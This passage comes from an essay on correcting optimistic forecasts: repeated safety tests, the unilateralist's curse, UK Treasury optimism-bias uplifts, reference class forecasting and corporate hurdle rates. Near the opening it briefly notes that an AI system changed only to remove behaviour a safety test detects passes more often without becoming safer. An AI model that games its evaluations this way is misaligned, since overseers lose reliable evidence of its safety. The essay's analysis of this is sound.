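A pass is weaker evidence of safety when a version can take the test several times. Suppose 20% of versions are unsafe, and the test passes 90% of safe versions and 10% of unsafe ones. With one attempt each, 2.7% of the versions that pass are unsafe. With up to five independent attempts, nearly all safe versions and about 41% of unsafe ones eventually pass, so the unsafe share of passing versions rises to 9.3%.

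A board that sees only the final pass can't tell these situations apart. If it also sees the failures, it has much better evidence than a single test would give. A version that failed four times before passing has a more than 99% chance of being unsafe, because a safe version would almost never fail four times in a row. The simplest remedy is therefore to report every attempt.

The developer could instead make each test stricter. To keep the chance of a wrong pass at 10% over five attempts, each attempt can wrongly pass at most 2.1% of unsafe versions. Or it could run the test five times and require at least three passes. An unsafe version would then pass only 0.9% of the time, and a safe one 99% of the time.

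These figures hold only if the errors are independent. If the test always misses the same kind of flaw, the same 10% of unsafe versions pass however often the developer repeats it, and requiring three passes out of five doesn't catch them.

Developers usually change a system after it fails a test, and the change can be a good reason to test it again. But if the change only removes the behaviour that the test detects, the system becomes more likely to pass without becoming safer.

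### When any one party can act

Selection can also happen among decision-makers. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which several parties could each take the same step alone, and each judges whether it would be good for everyone. The step is taken if the most optimistic party favours it, so harmful steps happen too often, even though nobody is selfish and nobody's estimates are biased. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse and illustrates it with Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and had not. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

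The arithmetic is the same as for repeated tests. Suppose a step has a true value of −1 and each party's estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. One party acting alone would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With four parties, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with five it is 58%.

Each party should therefore require a higher estimate before acting than it would if it were the only one able to act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the thresholds for steps whose value averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A lone party should act on any positive estimate. With two parties, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

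The threshold is 0.54 because the expected value of acting is zero for a party with exactly that estimate. Shrinkage halves the estimate to 0.27, which still favours acting. But the party's decision makes a difference only if the other party has decided not to act, which means that the other's estimate was below 0.54. That is evidence against the step, and it lowers the expected value by another 0.27, to zero. Experienced auction bidders reason the same way when they bid less than they think an item is worth, because they will win mainly when the others think it is worth less.

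The 0.54 threshold applies when both parties follow the rule. If the other party acts on any positive estimate, the careful party should raise its threshold to about 0.84, because the other's refusal is now stronger evidence against acting. The higher threshold doesn't stop the other party from acting when its own estimate is positive.

When several AI developers could each release a system with the same dangerous capability, each should require a lower stated risk than it would if it were the only one. The adjustment should be smaller if they all rely on similar tests, because their errors are then similar and each learns little from a rival's decision not to release. The model leaves out the profit a developer makes from its own release, which is a separate reason to release.

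Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do these calculations. They suggest that the parties share their evidence, take a majority vote or defer to existing laws. In their five-party model, a majority vote comes close to the best possible result. As a precedent, American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to pause recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together, which they did at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

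One objection is that much progress has come from people who ignored their peers. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse partly made up for it. This is plausible, but it means the right adjustment depends on how strongly other pressures already discourage people from acting alone.

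The curse works in reverse when any one party can block a step. If each member of a release board has a veto, the most pessimistic member decides, and the board will reject too many good systems. Each member should therefore require stronger evidence before using the veto.

### The dispute over the prior

All these thresholds depend on a prior, and people can disagree about the prior as much as about the original estimate. This is the main objection to shrinkage in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), an essay by a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell. Muehlhauser calls the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward", but Coverage Critic replies that the data for a well-founded prior rarely exist in philanthropy, and that an invented prior only makes guesswork look methodical. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness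 Models* partly concedes the point, saying that GiveWell does not know whether its adjustments for the curse are right because it typically never observes the true values needed to check them.

Taking an estimate at face value also implies a prior. It means setting the weight w to 1, which is correct only if the estimate contains no noise or if the true values of such options vary without limit. Hardly anyone believes either. A rough prior may be wrong, but it can easily be more accurate than the one implied by w = 1.

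This reply doesn't justify much confidence in any particular number, but a decision-maker can try a range of priors and see whether the decision changes. In Rasmusen's main case, if people disagree about whether new options are worth 80 or 95 on average, the threshold is between 105 and 120. Everyone should accept an option with an estimate of 125 and reject one with an estimate of 103. The dispute matters only for estimates between 105 and 120, where more testing is likely to be most useful. Coverage Critic gives similar advice, which is to assess an option with several different models and to prefer options whose results will show whether the models work.

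A manager can also infer part of the prior from the estimates. If the errors are independent of the true values, the variance of the estimates is V + N. If the estimates have a standard deviation of about 21, and repeated measurements show that the noise has a standard deviation of 15, then the true values have a standard deviation of about 15. This method needs a fair number of comparable options, and repeated measurements do not reveal an error that affects every measurement equally.

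Coverage Critic accepts that shrinkage may be an excellent solution for organisations with many past forecasts and precise measurements of the outcomes. Agencies that build roads and railways come closer to having such records than most charities.

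## Percentage uplifts in public project planning

The UK government corrects forecasts for public projects by percentages based on how wrong earlier forecasts were. Under the 2026 Green Book, officials measure the average difference between forecast and outcome on similar projects, preferably their own organisation's. At the start of an appraisal, before studying the new project's risks in detail, they raise its estimated costs and duration and cut its estimated benefits accordingly, which is recalibration with a constant factor. They reduce the adjustment as they find ways to prevent specific risks.

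*Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), from HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, gives the example of an unusual civil engineering project with a forecast cost of £100m. The uplift for this type of project is 66%, so the adjusted cost is £166m. Officials then identify a risk that would add £30m to the cost, and spend £10m on a measure that rules it out. They add the £10m to the forecast, which becomes £110m, and take the £30m off the uplift, which leaves £36m, for a new total of £146m. The department uses the £36m to work out how much to hold in reserve, and the project's managers do not normally receive it.

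The Treasury subtracts the full £30m, which treats the risk as if it had been certain to happen. If its chance was 40%, it contributed £12m to the expected cost, so preventing it should lower the uplift only from £66m to £54m, for a total of £164m. The £10m measure would then save a net £2m on average, rather than £20m. The measure would cost more than it saved if the chance was below one in three.

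### The generic uplifts

Departments without records of their own can use the Treasury's generic uplifts.

| Type of project | Cost: starting uplift | Cost: lower bound | Duration: starting uplift | Duration: lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings, such as offices and general hospitals | 24% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Non-standard buildings, such as specialist hospitals | 51% | 4% | 39% | 2% |
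| Standard civil engineering, such as most new roads | 44% | 3% | 20% | 1% |
| Non-standard civil engineering, such as innovative rail projects | 66% | 6% | 25% | 3% |
| Equipment and development, such as IT systems | 200% | 10% | 54% | 10% |
| Outsourcing (operating costs) | 41% | 0% | – | – |

The Treasury misleadingly calls the starting values "upper bounds". HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* relates them to the average past overrun, measured from the outline business case, an early version of the plan, so many projects will overrun by more. The lower bounds are what a well-managed project should aim for by the time it awards the main contract.

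Officials reduce the uplift by judging how well they have dealt with each common cause of overruns. In the Treasury's example, a specialist hospital with a forecast cost of £100m starts with an uplift of 51%, which brings the estimate to £151m. Its planners choose an experienced contractor, reuse a proven design and improve the business case, among other things. They judge that this deals with 24% of the causes, so the uplift falls to 39%. The measures cost £0.9m and reduce the expected cost by £12m. The uplift should ideally fall to 4% by the time of the contract.

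The people whose optimism the correction was meant to offset can therefore remove almost all of it on their own judgment. The Treasury tries to prevent this by asking for clear, independently verified evidence before any reduction.

The figures come from the *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002), which the Treasury commissioned from the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald. The consultants looked at 80 projects from the previous 20 years, each costing more than £40m in 2001 prices, and found enough information on 50. They divided these by project type and procurement method, so some averages rest on few projects. One project greatly inflated the 214% figure for equipment and development. Another, which ran into a major environmental problem, strongly influenced the figure for standard civil engineering.

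The oldest of these projects date from about the early 1980s, but the Treasury used the resulting 66% in its June 2026 example. Mott MacDonald saw signs that forecasts had improved over the period, and credited better risk management and closer monitoring of costs. If that improvement was real and has continued, the uplifts are now too high. However, Flyvbjerg found that infrastructure cost estimates did not improve over 70 years, which suggests otherwise.

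The consultants found no correlation between a project's size and its percentage overrun. They concluded that smaller projects would have similar overruns, although their sample contained only large ones. They also found several cases where planners had apparently aimed for whatever cost would win approval. An average uplift covers deliberate underestimates as well as honest ones, as long as the mix of the two stays the same.

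The duration figures compare the planned and actual length of the works, so a project that starts and finishes a year late has an overrun of zero. Adding 20% to the construction time of a new road therefore does not allow for delays before construction starts.

The study is of little help with benefits. Conventionally procured projects cost 47% more than forecast on average, while their benefits fell short by only 2%. But the consultants often had to rely on interviewees' opinions, because some business cases had not stated the expected benefits and most projects had no later review. By contrast, the rail projects in Flyvbjerg's traffic data carried only about half the passengers forecast.

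The Treasury's table therefore has no percentages for benefits. HM Treasury tells officials who lack other evidence to work out how far the benefits could fall before the project stopped being worthwhile, and how likely such a fall is. In another of the 2026 examples, a scheme brings benefits of £3.54m for an initial investment of £2m and later costs of £0.96m, a net gain of £0.58m. Either a 16% fall in benefits or a 29% overrun on the investment would reduce this gain to zero. If the investment were a standard building, the 24% uplift would leave a gain of about £0.1m. If it were a non-standard building, the 51% uplift would turn the gain into a loss of about £0.44m.

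### Uplifts compared with higher thresholds

Officials could instead leave the forecasts unchanged and require a higher benefit-cost ratio. Suppose that all of a project's costs are construction costs and that its benefits are forecast accurately. If its costs need a 66% uplift, the project breaks even at a stated ratio of 1.66. The equivalent threshold is 1.24 for a standard building and 3 for an IT system. A single threshold of 2 would therefore reject some buildings whose benefits exceed their costs and approve some IT systems whose costs exceed their benefits.

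Local authorities and others consulted for HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) complained about rules that fund a project only if its benefit-cost ratio is above a value such as 1 or 2. They said the value becomes a target, so staff put too much effort into finding benefits they can express in money and too little into judging the project as a whole. The Treasury responded that it does not endorse arbitrary thresholds as the sole means of deciding what to fund. The complaint was not about optimism, but a threshold of 2 set to allow for optimism would create the same incentive.

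Planners can also demand more of a project by raising the discount rate, which reduces the weight of future costs and benefits. The Treasury's former rate of 6% included an implicit allowance for risk. But Mott MacDonald reports that official guidance advised against raising the rate further to allow for optimism in most projects. Risks differ too much between projects, and a higher rate favours those whose costs come late. For example, a £100m cost in 30 years counts as £36m today at the current rate of 3.5%, but only £17m at 6%. If planners have underestimated that cost, a higher rate understates it further.

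### Reference class forecasting

An average overrun does not show how much overruns vary, so *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) uses the whole range of past outcomes instead. Flyvbjerg wrote this guidance with the consultancy COWI for the UK Department for Transport. Its method, reference class forecasting, counters the planning fallacy by making planners start from how similar projects turned out.

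Planners first choose a reference class of past projects. It has to be broad enough for meaningful statistics, which normally means at least ten projects, and narrow enough for the projects to be comparable with the new one. Planners then work out what share of these projects overran their budgets by 10%, 20% and so on. Finally, they decide where the new project belongs in this distribution. Unless they have evidence that it differs from the others, they treat it as an average member of the class, whose budget is likely to be too low by as much as the others' were. Flyvbjerg warns that this last step involves intuition, so optimism can return.

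His data cover 252 projects in Europe and North America. He compared each project's final cost with its budget at the time of the decision to build, both in constant prices.

| Type of project | Number of projects | Uplift for an even chance of overrun | Uplift for a one-in-five chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |

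Half of the road projects overran by more than 15%, and a fifth by more than 32%. A new road with an initial budget of £100m therefore needs £115m for an even chance of staying within budget, and £132m for a four-in-five chance. A metro line with an initial budget of £300m needs £420m or £471m. (The guidance gives £504m for the second figure, but that would be an uplift of 68%.)

Of the road's £32m uplift, £15m corrects the bias and the rest is caution. How much caution makes sense depends on who is paying. A department that funds many projects can use savings on some to cover overruns on others, so a 50% chance of overrun on each may be acceptable. For a stand-alone project whose owner cannot get more money, Flyvbjerg recommends an 80% or 90% chance of staying within budget. Homes England, the government's housing agency, presents the need to choose a level of caution as an advantage of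 the method, because it leads to an open discussion of how much risk the funders are willing to take.

Bridges and tunnels need an uplift 8 percentage points higher than roads to correct the bias, but 23 points higher for a four-in-five chance of staying within budget, because overruns on bridges and tunnels vary more. A single uplift that combined bias and caution would hide this difference.

The uplift that gives an even chance of staying within budget is the median overrun, but a department that pays for many projects needs to know the mean. Flyvbjerg treats the two as the same, which is correct only if equally large savings balance the very large overruns, and they rarely do. Roads in his set of 258 projects ran 20.4% over budget on average, compared with the median of 15% here. The samples are not identical, but if the mean here is also 20.4%, a department that added 15% to the budgets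 of a hundred £100m roads would end up about £540m short.

Flyvbjerg is also stricter than the Treasury about reducing an uplift. He sees a case for it only when a project's planners have done more to analyse and prevent risks than was usual in the reference class. This seems right, because the managers of past projects also prevented some risks, and the recorded overruns already reflect that work. A new project that takes the usual precautions should therefore get the full uplift.

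### Whether the uplifts have worked

The original data for both sets of uplifts come from projects that predate the uplifts. These data show that forecasts needed correcting, but only a comparison with final costs can show whether the corrected forecasts were accurate. If planners accept a one-in-five chance of overrun, about a fifth of their projects should still exceed the corrected budget.

Such a test needs many projects. If the uplift were right, an evaluator would expect 4 of 20 projects to exceed the corrected budget, and the chance of 8 or more doing so would be about 3%. Suppose she concludes that the uplift is too small only if at least 8 do. If the true chance of overrun were 40%, twice what the planners intended, she would still miss the problem about 42% of the time.

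The evidence from practice is less direct. Ten years after the Treasury introduced its uplifts, the National Audit Office's *Over-optimism in government projects* (2013) described unrealistic expectations as a particularly persistent problem, despite wide recognition among managers and Treasury guidance on it. This suggests the guidance had not solved the problem. But the report drew its examples from the Office's own earlier reports, and examples of projects in trouble can't show how accurate corrected forecasts were on average, or whether the fault lay with the uplifts or with officials who failed to apply them.

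The Department for Transport has kept revising its uplifts. Reference class forecasting has been the standard method for UK transport projects since 2004, according to the department's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*. That report contains new reference classes, including one for operating costs. The department also commissioned *Optimism Bias Study*, in which De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues recommended changes to the uplifts. The same group's *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (2021) examined later research by Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy.

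Updating the uplift is a good habit, but it can go wrong if officials do not keep the original forecasts. Suppose that planners forecast £100m for a railway, the department adds 40%, and the railway costs £140m. An official who sees only the corrected forecast might conclude that planners are no longer optimistic and drop the uplift. If planners were in fact just as optimistic, the next railway forecast at £100m would overrun by 40%. Officials have to compare the final cost with the planners' £100m to estimate the right uplift, and with the corrected £140m to check whether the uplift worked.

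The case for the uplifts therefore still rests mainly on inference from uncorrected forecasts. It holds only if new projects resemble the old ones and planners do not change their estimates in response to the uplifts.

### Disputes about the data

Every project could be placed in several reference classes, and the choice can matter more than anything else in the calculation. In Flyvbjerg's scheme, a guided bus on rubber wheels counts as a road and one on tracks counts as rail, so the uplift for an even chance of overrun is 15% for the first and 40% for the second. Under the Treasury's table, a £100m hospital becomes £124m if officials classify it as standard and £151m if they classify it as non-standard. A promoter who wants approval has a reason to prefer the class with the lower uplift. Flyvbjerg warns that optimism can return in a similar way when a project has several elements, such as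 a road with a large bridge, and planners may choose whether to apply one uplift or several.

Flyvbjerg uses only a few broad classes so that each contains enough projects. He argues that this doesn't group unlike projects together, because the differences within each class are small. His tests found no significant difference in overruns between metros, conventional railways and high-speed lines, or between British and foreign roads. The comparison for roads is fairly convincing because it includes 128 British projects and 44 foreign ones. For rail he had only three British projects, and he acknowledges that a test with so few could easily miss a large difference. He had too little data on cycle paths, local roads and light rail, so he assigned them to classes by judgment.

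The uplifts for stations and IT systems had to be taken from Mott MacDonald's ranges, without the underlying distribution. A planner can therefore choose an uplift that gives a railway an 80% chance of staying within budget, but can't do the same for its ticketing software.

Flyvbjerg considered every project for which he could get cost data, rather than a random sample, and rejected 85 of the 353 because their data were poor. He gives several reasons why the remaining projects may look better than those left out. Well-run projects probably keep better records. Managers with large overruns have reason to withhold their figures, and those who do answer may pick the forecast and final cost that make their project look best. He concludes that his uplifts are probably too low. They could also be too high, since projects that go badly wrong tend to attract inquiries that produce data.

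He could have raised the uplifts to allow for this, but decided against it because nobody knows the size of the bias, and a guess would bring back the subjectivity he wanted to remove. That is a reasonable policy for official guidance, but it means that a one-in-five chance of overrun describes the projects in the sample and may understate the risk for others.

The choice of baseline probably affects the figures most. Planners usually estimate costs before they have settled the design, and projects often grow afterwards. If a town approves a two-lane bridge and then asks for four lanes, the extra cost is arguably not a forecasting error. Overruns tend to be much smaller when measured from a later, more detailed estimate. Mott MacDonald found an average cost overrun of only 1% on privately financed projects, compared with 47% on conventional ones. This is partly because private contractors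 had been paid to take on many of the risks, but Mott MacDonald also measured the private projects from the full business case and the conventional ones from an earlier stage.

Flyvbjerg replies that changes of scope and other unplanned events are normal in transport projects, so experienced planners should expect them and budget for them. He adds that when he could not find the estimate made at approval, he usually had to use a later one, which makes the overrun look smaller. His baseline is the right one for deciding whether to build, because the forecast available then is the one that needs correcting. It is less suitable for judging the estimators' skill, because they could not have known that the town would want four lanes. If the extra lanes bring extra benefits, a correction that counts only their cost makes the project look worse than it is.

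Another difficulty with the baseline is that Flyvbjerg did not know how much the original budgets already allowed for overruns. Suppose they allowed nothing, and the planners of a new £100m road add 10% for overruns before applying the 32% uplift. The budget becomes £145m instead of £132m, because the planners have corrected for the same optimism twice.

An uplift is valid only for forecasts prepared in the same way and at the same stage as the forecasts it was derived from. The Treasury's 66% relates to outline business cases, so a department that applies it to a detailed estimate just before the contract will probably overcorrect. Flyvbjerg's 15% for roads is measured from the decision to build, so a department that applies it to a first sketch will probably not correct enough.

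## Hurdle rates and cash-flow haircuts in company investment

The Treasury corrects forecasts, whereas companies often leave them unchanged and demand a higher return. Companies compare payments at different dates by discounting, which converts a future payment into the sum that would grow to that amount if invested today. At a discount rate of 10%, £110 in a year is worth £100 now, and £100 in n years is worth £100/1.1ⁿ.

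A company's cost of capital is the return its lenders and shareholders could expect from other investments with the same risk. The standard textbook advice is to accept every project whose expected return is above this cost. In practice the hurdle rate, the minimum return a company demands, is often much higher. In early 2014, for example, managers at the software company Intuit put its cost of capital at 9 to 9.5% and its hurdle rate at 15%.

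A hurdle rate is a decision threshold, and companies can raise it to allow for optimistic forecasts. But they also have other reasons to set a high rate, and raising it corrects some kinds of optimism much better than others.

### How far hurdle rates exceed the cost of capital

For *Corporate Discount Rates*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) took their figures from conference calls in which managers discuss their plans with analysts and investors. Their team read 74,000 paragraphs from calls between 2002 and 2021. The hurdle rates average 15.7%, while the companies' own estimates of their cost of capital average 8.4%.

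More than half of this gap comes from the way companies treat overheads. Many leave some head-office costs out of a project's forecast and set a higher hurdle to make up for them. In the 15% of observations where the forecasts clearly included all overheads, the average hurdle was 11.5%, about 3 points above the average cost of capital. So companies do use hurdle rates to correct forecasts they know are too favourable, though here the cause is a known omission rather than optimism.

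*Why Do Firms Use High Discount Rates* (Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues, 2016) surveyed chief financial officers and found that hurdle rates averaged twice the cost of capital. Kellogg Insight's *Why Do Companies Turn Down Profitable Investments* gives the figures as 15% and about 8%, from 127 replies. If some of these companies also left out overheads, the real gap is smaller.

Finance officers think the forecasts they receive are optimistic. Rasmusen describes a 1987 survey of Fortune 500 companies by Pruitt and Gitman, in which 80% of respondents said investment proposals overstated revenue. About 37% thought this was intentional, and 36% blamed inexperience. The survey recorded opinions, not forecast errors, so it can't be used to work out how large a correction should be.

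The survey suggests that many companies already correct forecasts in another way. Of the respondents, 59% agreed that the people who evaluate forecasts generally consider them optimistic and adjust them, while 20% disagreed. If a company's evaluators do this and its hurdle rate also includes an allowance for optimism, the company is correcting for optimism twice.

### Events that the forecast leaves out

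According to Ruback's *Downsides and DCF* (discounted cash flow) (2011), managers' forecasts often ignore unlikely bad events, which makes them too high on average. Academics generally prefer to cut such forecasts, while practitioners typically raise the discount rate. Ruback argues that the right choice depends on whether the damage is temporary or permanent.

Suppose a company with a 10% cost of capital forecasts that a warehouse will bring in £100 a year for ever. A constant, endless income is worth the yearly amount divided by the discount rate, so the warehouse looks worth £1,000.

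Now suppose the forecast ignores a 5% chance each year of a flood that wipes out income for that year only. Average income is then £95 a year, and the warehouse is worth £950. The company should cut the forecast by 5% and leave the discount rate at 10%.

If a flood would close the warehouse for good, the company should also add the yearly chance of closure to the discount rate, as Ruback (2010), in *Valuation when Cash Flow Forecasts are Biased*, recommends:

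95 / (0.10 + 0.05) = £633

Adding up the individual payments gives the same answer. The chance that the warehouse is still open for its nth payment is 0.95ⁿ, so the payment is worth £100 × (0.95/1.1)ⁿ today, and the sum of all the payments is £633.

The two adjustments cover different years, so they don't count the same risk twice. The cut allows for the chance that the warehouse closes before the first payment, and the higher rate allows for the further chance of closure in each later year. If the company raised the rate to 15% but left the forecast at £100, it would get a value of £667, which is too high.

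The same 5% chance of a flood therefore reduces the value by 5% if the damage is temporary and by 37% if it is permanent. A company needs to know whether the damage would be permanent as well as how often floods occur.

The company could also leave the forecast at £100 and raise the rate to 15.8%, because 1.1/0.95 is 1.158. This values the warehouse at £633 and gives the right value for each year's payment. A higher hurdle rate can correct exactly for a project's chance of ending, provided the chance is the same every year.

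### Income that is always below forecast

A higher rate works badly when forecasts are too high by the same percentage every year. Suppose the warehouse has no floods, but its income is always 20% below forecast. The warehouse is then worth 80/0.10, or £800. Discounting the original forecast at 12.5% also gives £800, but the two corrections give different values for projects that pay out at other times. The table shows this for a company that expects a single payment of £100 and receives £80.

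| When the payment arrives | Correct value (£) | Value at 12.5% (£) | Rate that gives the correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 72.7 | 88.9 | 37.5% |
| After 5 years | 49.7 | 55.5 | 15.0% |
| After 10 years | 30.8 | 30.8 | 12.5% |
| After 20 years | 11.9 | 9.5 | 11.2% |

With a hurdle of 12.5%, the company would pay £80 for the one-year project and lose about £7 in present value. It would refuse to pay £11 for the twenty-year project, although that would be a good investment. The hurdle corrects too little for quick projects and too much for slow ones, because its effect compounds over time and the forecast error does not.

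Underestimated construction costs cause the same problem. If a project costs 25% more than forecast at the start, each pound the company spends buys a fifth less than it expected. The hurdle rates in the table also correct for this.

Gormsen and Huber found an average gap of 3 points between a cost of capital of 8.4% and a hurdle rate of 11.5%. This gap would offset a shortfall of less than 3% in a payment due after one year, 13% after five years and 43% after twenty. If companies use the gap to correct for optimism, they are assuming that shortfalls grow with the length of the forecast in roughly this way.

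Some forecasts overstate growth, and a higher discount rate is a reasonable remedy for them. If a company expects its income to grow by 5% a year and it grows by only 2%, the error compounds, and discounting the forecast at 13.2% instead of 10% corrects it in every year.

A large risk at the start of a project has the same effect as a constant overstatement. Suppose a drug has a 40% chance of approval and, if approved, would earn £100 a year for ever. Its expected earnings, discounted at 10%, are worth £400. Discounting the full £100 a year at 25% also gives £400, but the first year's payment is then worth £80 instead of £36, and the twentieth year's £1.2 instead of £5.9. In *Myth 4.4*, Damodaran (2016) criticises venture capitalists for raising discount rates to allow for the many young companies that fail. He would estimate the probability of failure separately and leave the discount rate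 unchanged.

Forecasts are also more optimistic at some companies than at others, so a single hurdle rate won't suit them all. IESE Insight, a business school's research digest, reports that financial forecasts are far more likely to be too high when a company's value depends on assets that are hard to price, such as brands, patents or an unusual business model.

### Other reasons for a high hurdle

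A company can have good reason to demand a return above its cost of capital even if its forecasters are unbiased. Rasmusen's model shows that selection is one reason. Economists have also proposed several explanations unrelated to forecast errors.

A company can gain by delaying an investment until it knows more about the returns. Suppose a factory costs £1,000 and is equally likely to earn £80 or £160 a year for ever, and the company will know which within a year. Average income is £120, a return of 12%, so at a 10% cost of capital building now gains £200 on average. If the company waits a year, it can choose to build only if income will be £160. That gives it an even chance of a £600 gain a year from now, worth £273 today. With the same spread of outcomes, average income would have to reach £133 before building now was as good as waiting, so the right hurdle rate is 13.3%. Jagannathan,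 Meier and Tarhan, in *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting*, use this reasoning to explain why companies add a premium to their cost of capital.

A company may also be short of managers. If its only available team starts a project that earns 12%, it may have to turn down a project next year that would earn 18%. In the 2016 survey by Jagannathan and colleagues, companies with high hurdles tended to have plenty of cash and little debt, which suggests that they lacked people rather than money.

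Evidence conflicts on whether limited access to finance widens the gap between a company's hurdle rate and its cost of capital. CFA Institute's *Why Do Firms Use High Discount Rates* (2017), a digest of the survey, reports that companies with limited access set hurdles closer to their cost of capital. Gormsen and Huber find the opposite, using an index of financial constraints. One of their examples is the pipeline company Kinder Morgan, whose finance chief explained a 15% hurdle by saying that the company had limited capital.

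A third explanation is that high hurdles restrain managers, who like to run larger businesses and so would invest too much even with accurate forecasts. On conference calls, many managers defend stable hurdle rates as a sign of prudence and a guard against empire building. Companies that face little competition can most easily hold their hurdles steady, and theirs have stayed fairly stable since 2002 while those of other companies have fallen.

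### Telling bias correction from the alternatives

Projects' actual returns can help distinguish these explanations from bias correction. Suppose the cost of capital is 10% and the hurdle is 12.5%. A long-lived project that just passes will earn 10% if the hurdle only offsets a constant 20% overstatement, but 12.5% if the hurdle reflects the value of waiting, scarce managers or a guard against empire building.

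Gormsen and Huber found 211 cases in which managers gave both a hurdle rate and the realised return on a project. Where the hurdle was 1 percentage point higher, the realised return was 1.26 percentage points higher on average. This counts against the idea that differences in hurdles merely offset differences in optimism, because realised returns would then be about the same whatever the hurdle. But managers chose which projects to mention, and these were not necessarily projects that had barely cleared the hurdle. Companies in riskier businesses may also have both higher hurdles and higher returns.

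In 1982, however, Hayes and Garvin, whom Rasmusen quotes, wrote that they had repeatedly seen pretax hurdle rates of 30% or more at companies whose actual pretax returns were below 20%. Optimistic forecasts would produce this pattern, but so would forecasts that left out overheads.

Gormsen and Huber conclude that optimism may contribute to high hurdle rates but is not needed to explain their level. They point out that the average hurdle rate, with overheads included, is 11.5%, below the 13.5% that American companies earned on their invested capital. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a few very profitable projects could raise the average return while projects near the hurdle did badly.

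Comparing the gap across companies also helps show why it exists. If hurdles correct for bias, the gap should be largest where past forecasts were most optimistic, and it should shrink once someone independent starts correcting them. If companies set high hurdles because waiting is valuable, the gap should grow when the future is uncertain and an investment is hard to reverse. Gormsen and Huber find some support for the value of waiting. When risk rises, hurdles rise more at companies whose assets are hard to put to another use.

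Rasmusen points out that scarce management time would not explain why finance officers consider revenue forecasts overstated. Scarce time could still be one reason for high hurdle rates, because a company can both be short of managers and receive optimistic forecasts.

Bias correction is unlikely to explain the whole gap between hurdle rates and the cost of capital, because hurdles change too slowly. Changes in a company's cost of capital have almost no effect on its hurdle within two years, and most companies change their hurdle less than once in five years. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) reports that the average gap in the United States widened from 3 percentage points in 2002 to 5 in 2020, partly because hurdles fell less than the cost of capital.

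Suppose a company keeps its hurdle rate at 12% while its cost of capital falls from 9% to 7%. For a project with constant, endless income, using the hurdle rate is at first equivalent to cutting the forecast income by 25%, and later by 42%. If the first cut was a good correction for the forecasters' optimism, and the forecasters have not changed, the second cut is too large.

### One high hurdle or corrected forecasts

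Companies have reasons to prefer a single, stable hurdle rate. According to the slides for *Sticky Discount Rates*, a related paper, it disciplines their divisions and saves executives from constantly estimating the cost of capital, which is hard to measure. Correcting each forecast separately also invites an argument over each one, and the person proposing the project usually knows the most about it.

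A single hurdle rate can work well if a company's projects are alike. Suppose a retail chain opens shops that each earn a steady income for ten years, always 20% below forecast. With a 10% cost of capital, a hurdle rate of about 15.5% leads to the same decisions as a 20% haircut on the forecast income. The same hurdle rate would be wrong for a warehouse that will last fifty years or a marketing campaign that will pay off within a year.

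Projects may also differ in risk. *The WACC Fallacy*, a study of companies that use one discount rate for all their divisions, gives the example of a project that pays a dollar a year forever. It is worth $10 at a rate of 10% and $12.50 at 8%, so an error of 2 percentage points in the rate changes the value by 25%.

The textbook response is to correct the forecast directly. Damodaran argues that the discount rate should reflect only the risk that income will vary while a business continues, and that people who raise it to cover other worries are likely to count them twice. He accepts a margin of safety in investment decisions, as long as investors recognise that too much caution has a cost. According to teaching slides from NYU Stern, holding many investments evens out estimation errors only if the errors are unbiased.

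Correcting cash-flow forecasts directly seems better than raising the discount rate when a company has a record of its forecasts. The company can apply a percentage cut to correct a constant overstatement, lower inflated growth rates and assign a probability to events that would end a project. Ruback shows that a higher discount rate is appropriate when a project has a constant yearly chance of permanent loss, but the company can calculate that increase from the probability of the loss.

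Such records may be more useful than many companies assume. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Distortions in Managerial Forecasts*, Ma, Ropele and colleagues matched a Bank of Italy survey of managers with their companies' accounts. A manager whose forecast was too high one year was more likely to forecast too high the next. They interpret this as a slow response to new information. If they are right, the errors could change direction when business conditions change, and a haircut based on a few bad years could become too large.

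Some company forecasts don't need a large haircut. Kaplan and Ruback (1995), in *The Valuation of Cash Flow Forecasts*, studied 51 takeovers and similar deals that relied heavily on borrowing. On average, the discounted cash-flow forecasts came within 10% of the deals' market values. However, the study compared forecasts with prices, not with the income that followed, and buyers may have shared the forecasters' optimism.

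Accurate cash-flow forecasts can still produce values that are too high. Bessembinder (2020), in *Discounted-Cash-Flow Value Estimates are Optimistic when Assumptions are Not*, shows that this happens when analysts are uncertain about the discount rate, even if their estimates of it are right on average. Suppose the correct rate for the £100-a-year warehouse is 10%, but analysts are equally likely to estimate 8% or 12%. They value it at £1,250 or £833, an average of £1,042, although it is worth £1,000. If it costs £950, its average estimated gain is £92 instead of £50. Bessembinder finds that under plausible assumptions the values of long-lived projects can be more than 25% too high. A haircut based only on past cash-flow errors would not correct for this.

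A company that starts correcting its forecasts should remove any allowance for optimism from its hurdle rate. If it cuts the warehouse's forecast to £80 but keeps the 12.5% rate, it values the warehouse at £640 instead of £800. To avoid this, it has to know how much of the rate allowed for optimism and how much allowed for overheads, scarce managers or the value of waiting.

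## Engineering margins for risks the analysis missed

Public planners and companies can often compare a forecast with similar completed projects. Engineers who assess a new rocket or reactor have much less data, because the design has never run and serious accidents are rare. They usually estimate the risk from the design itself, using probabilistic risk assessment.
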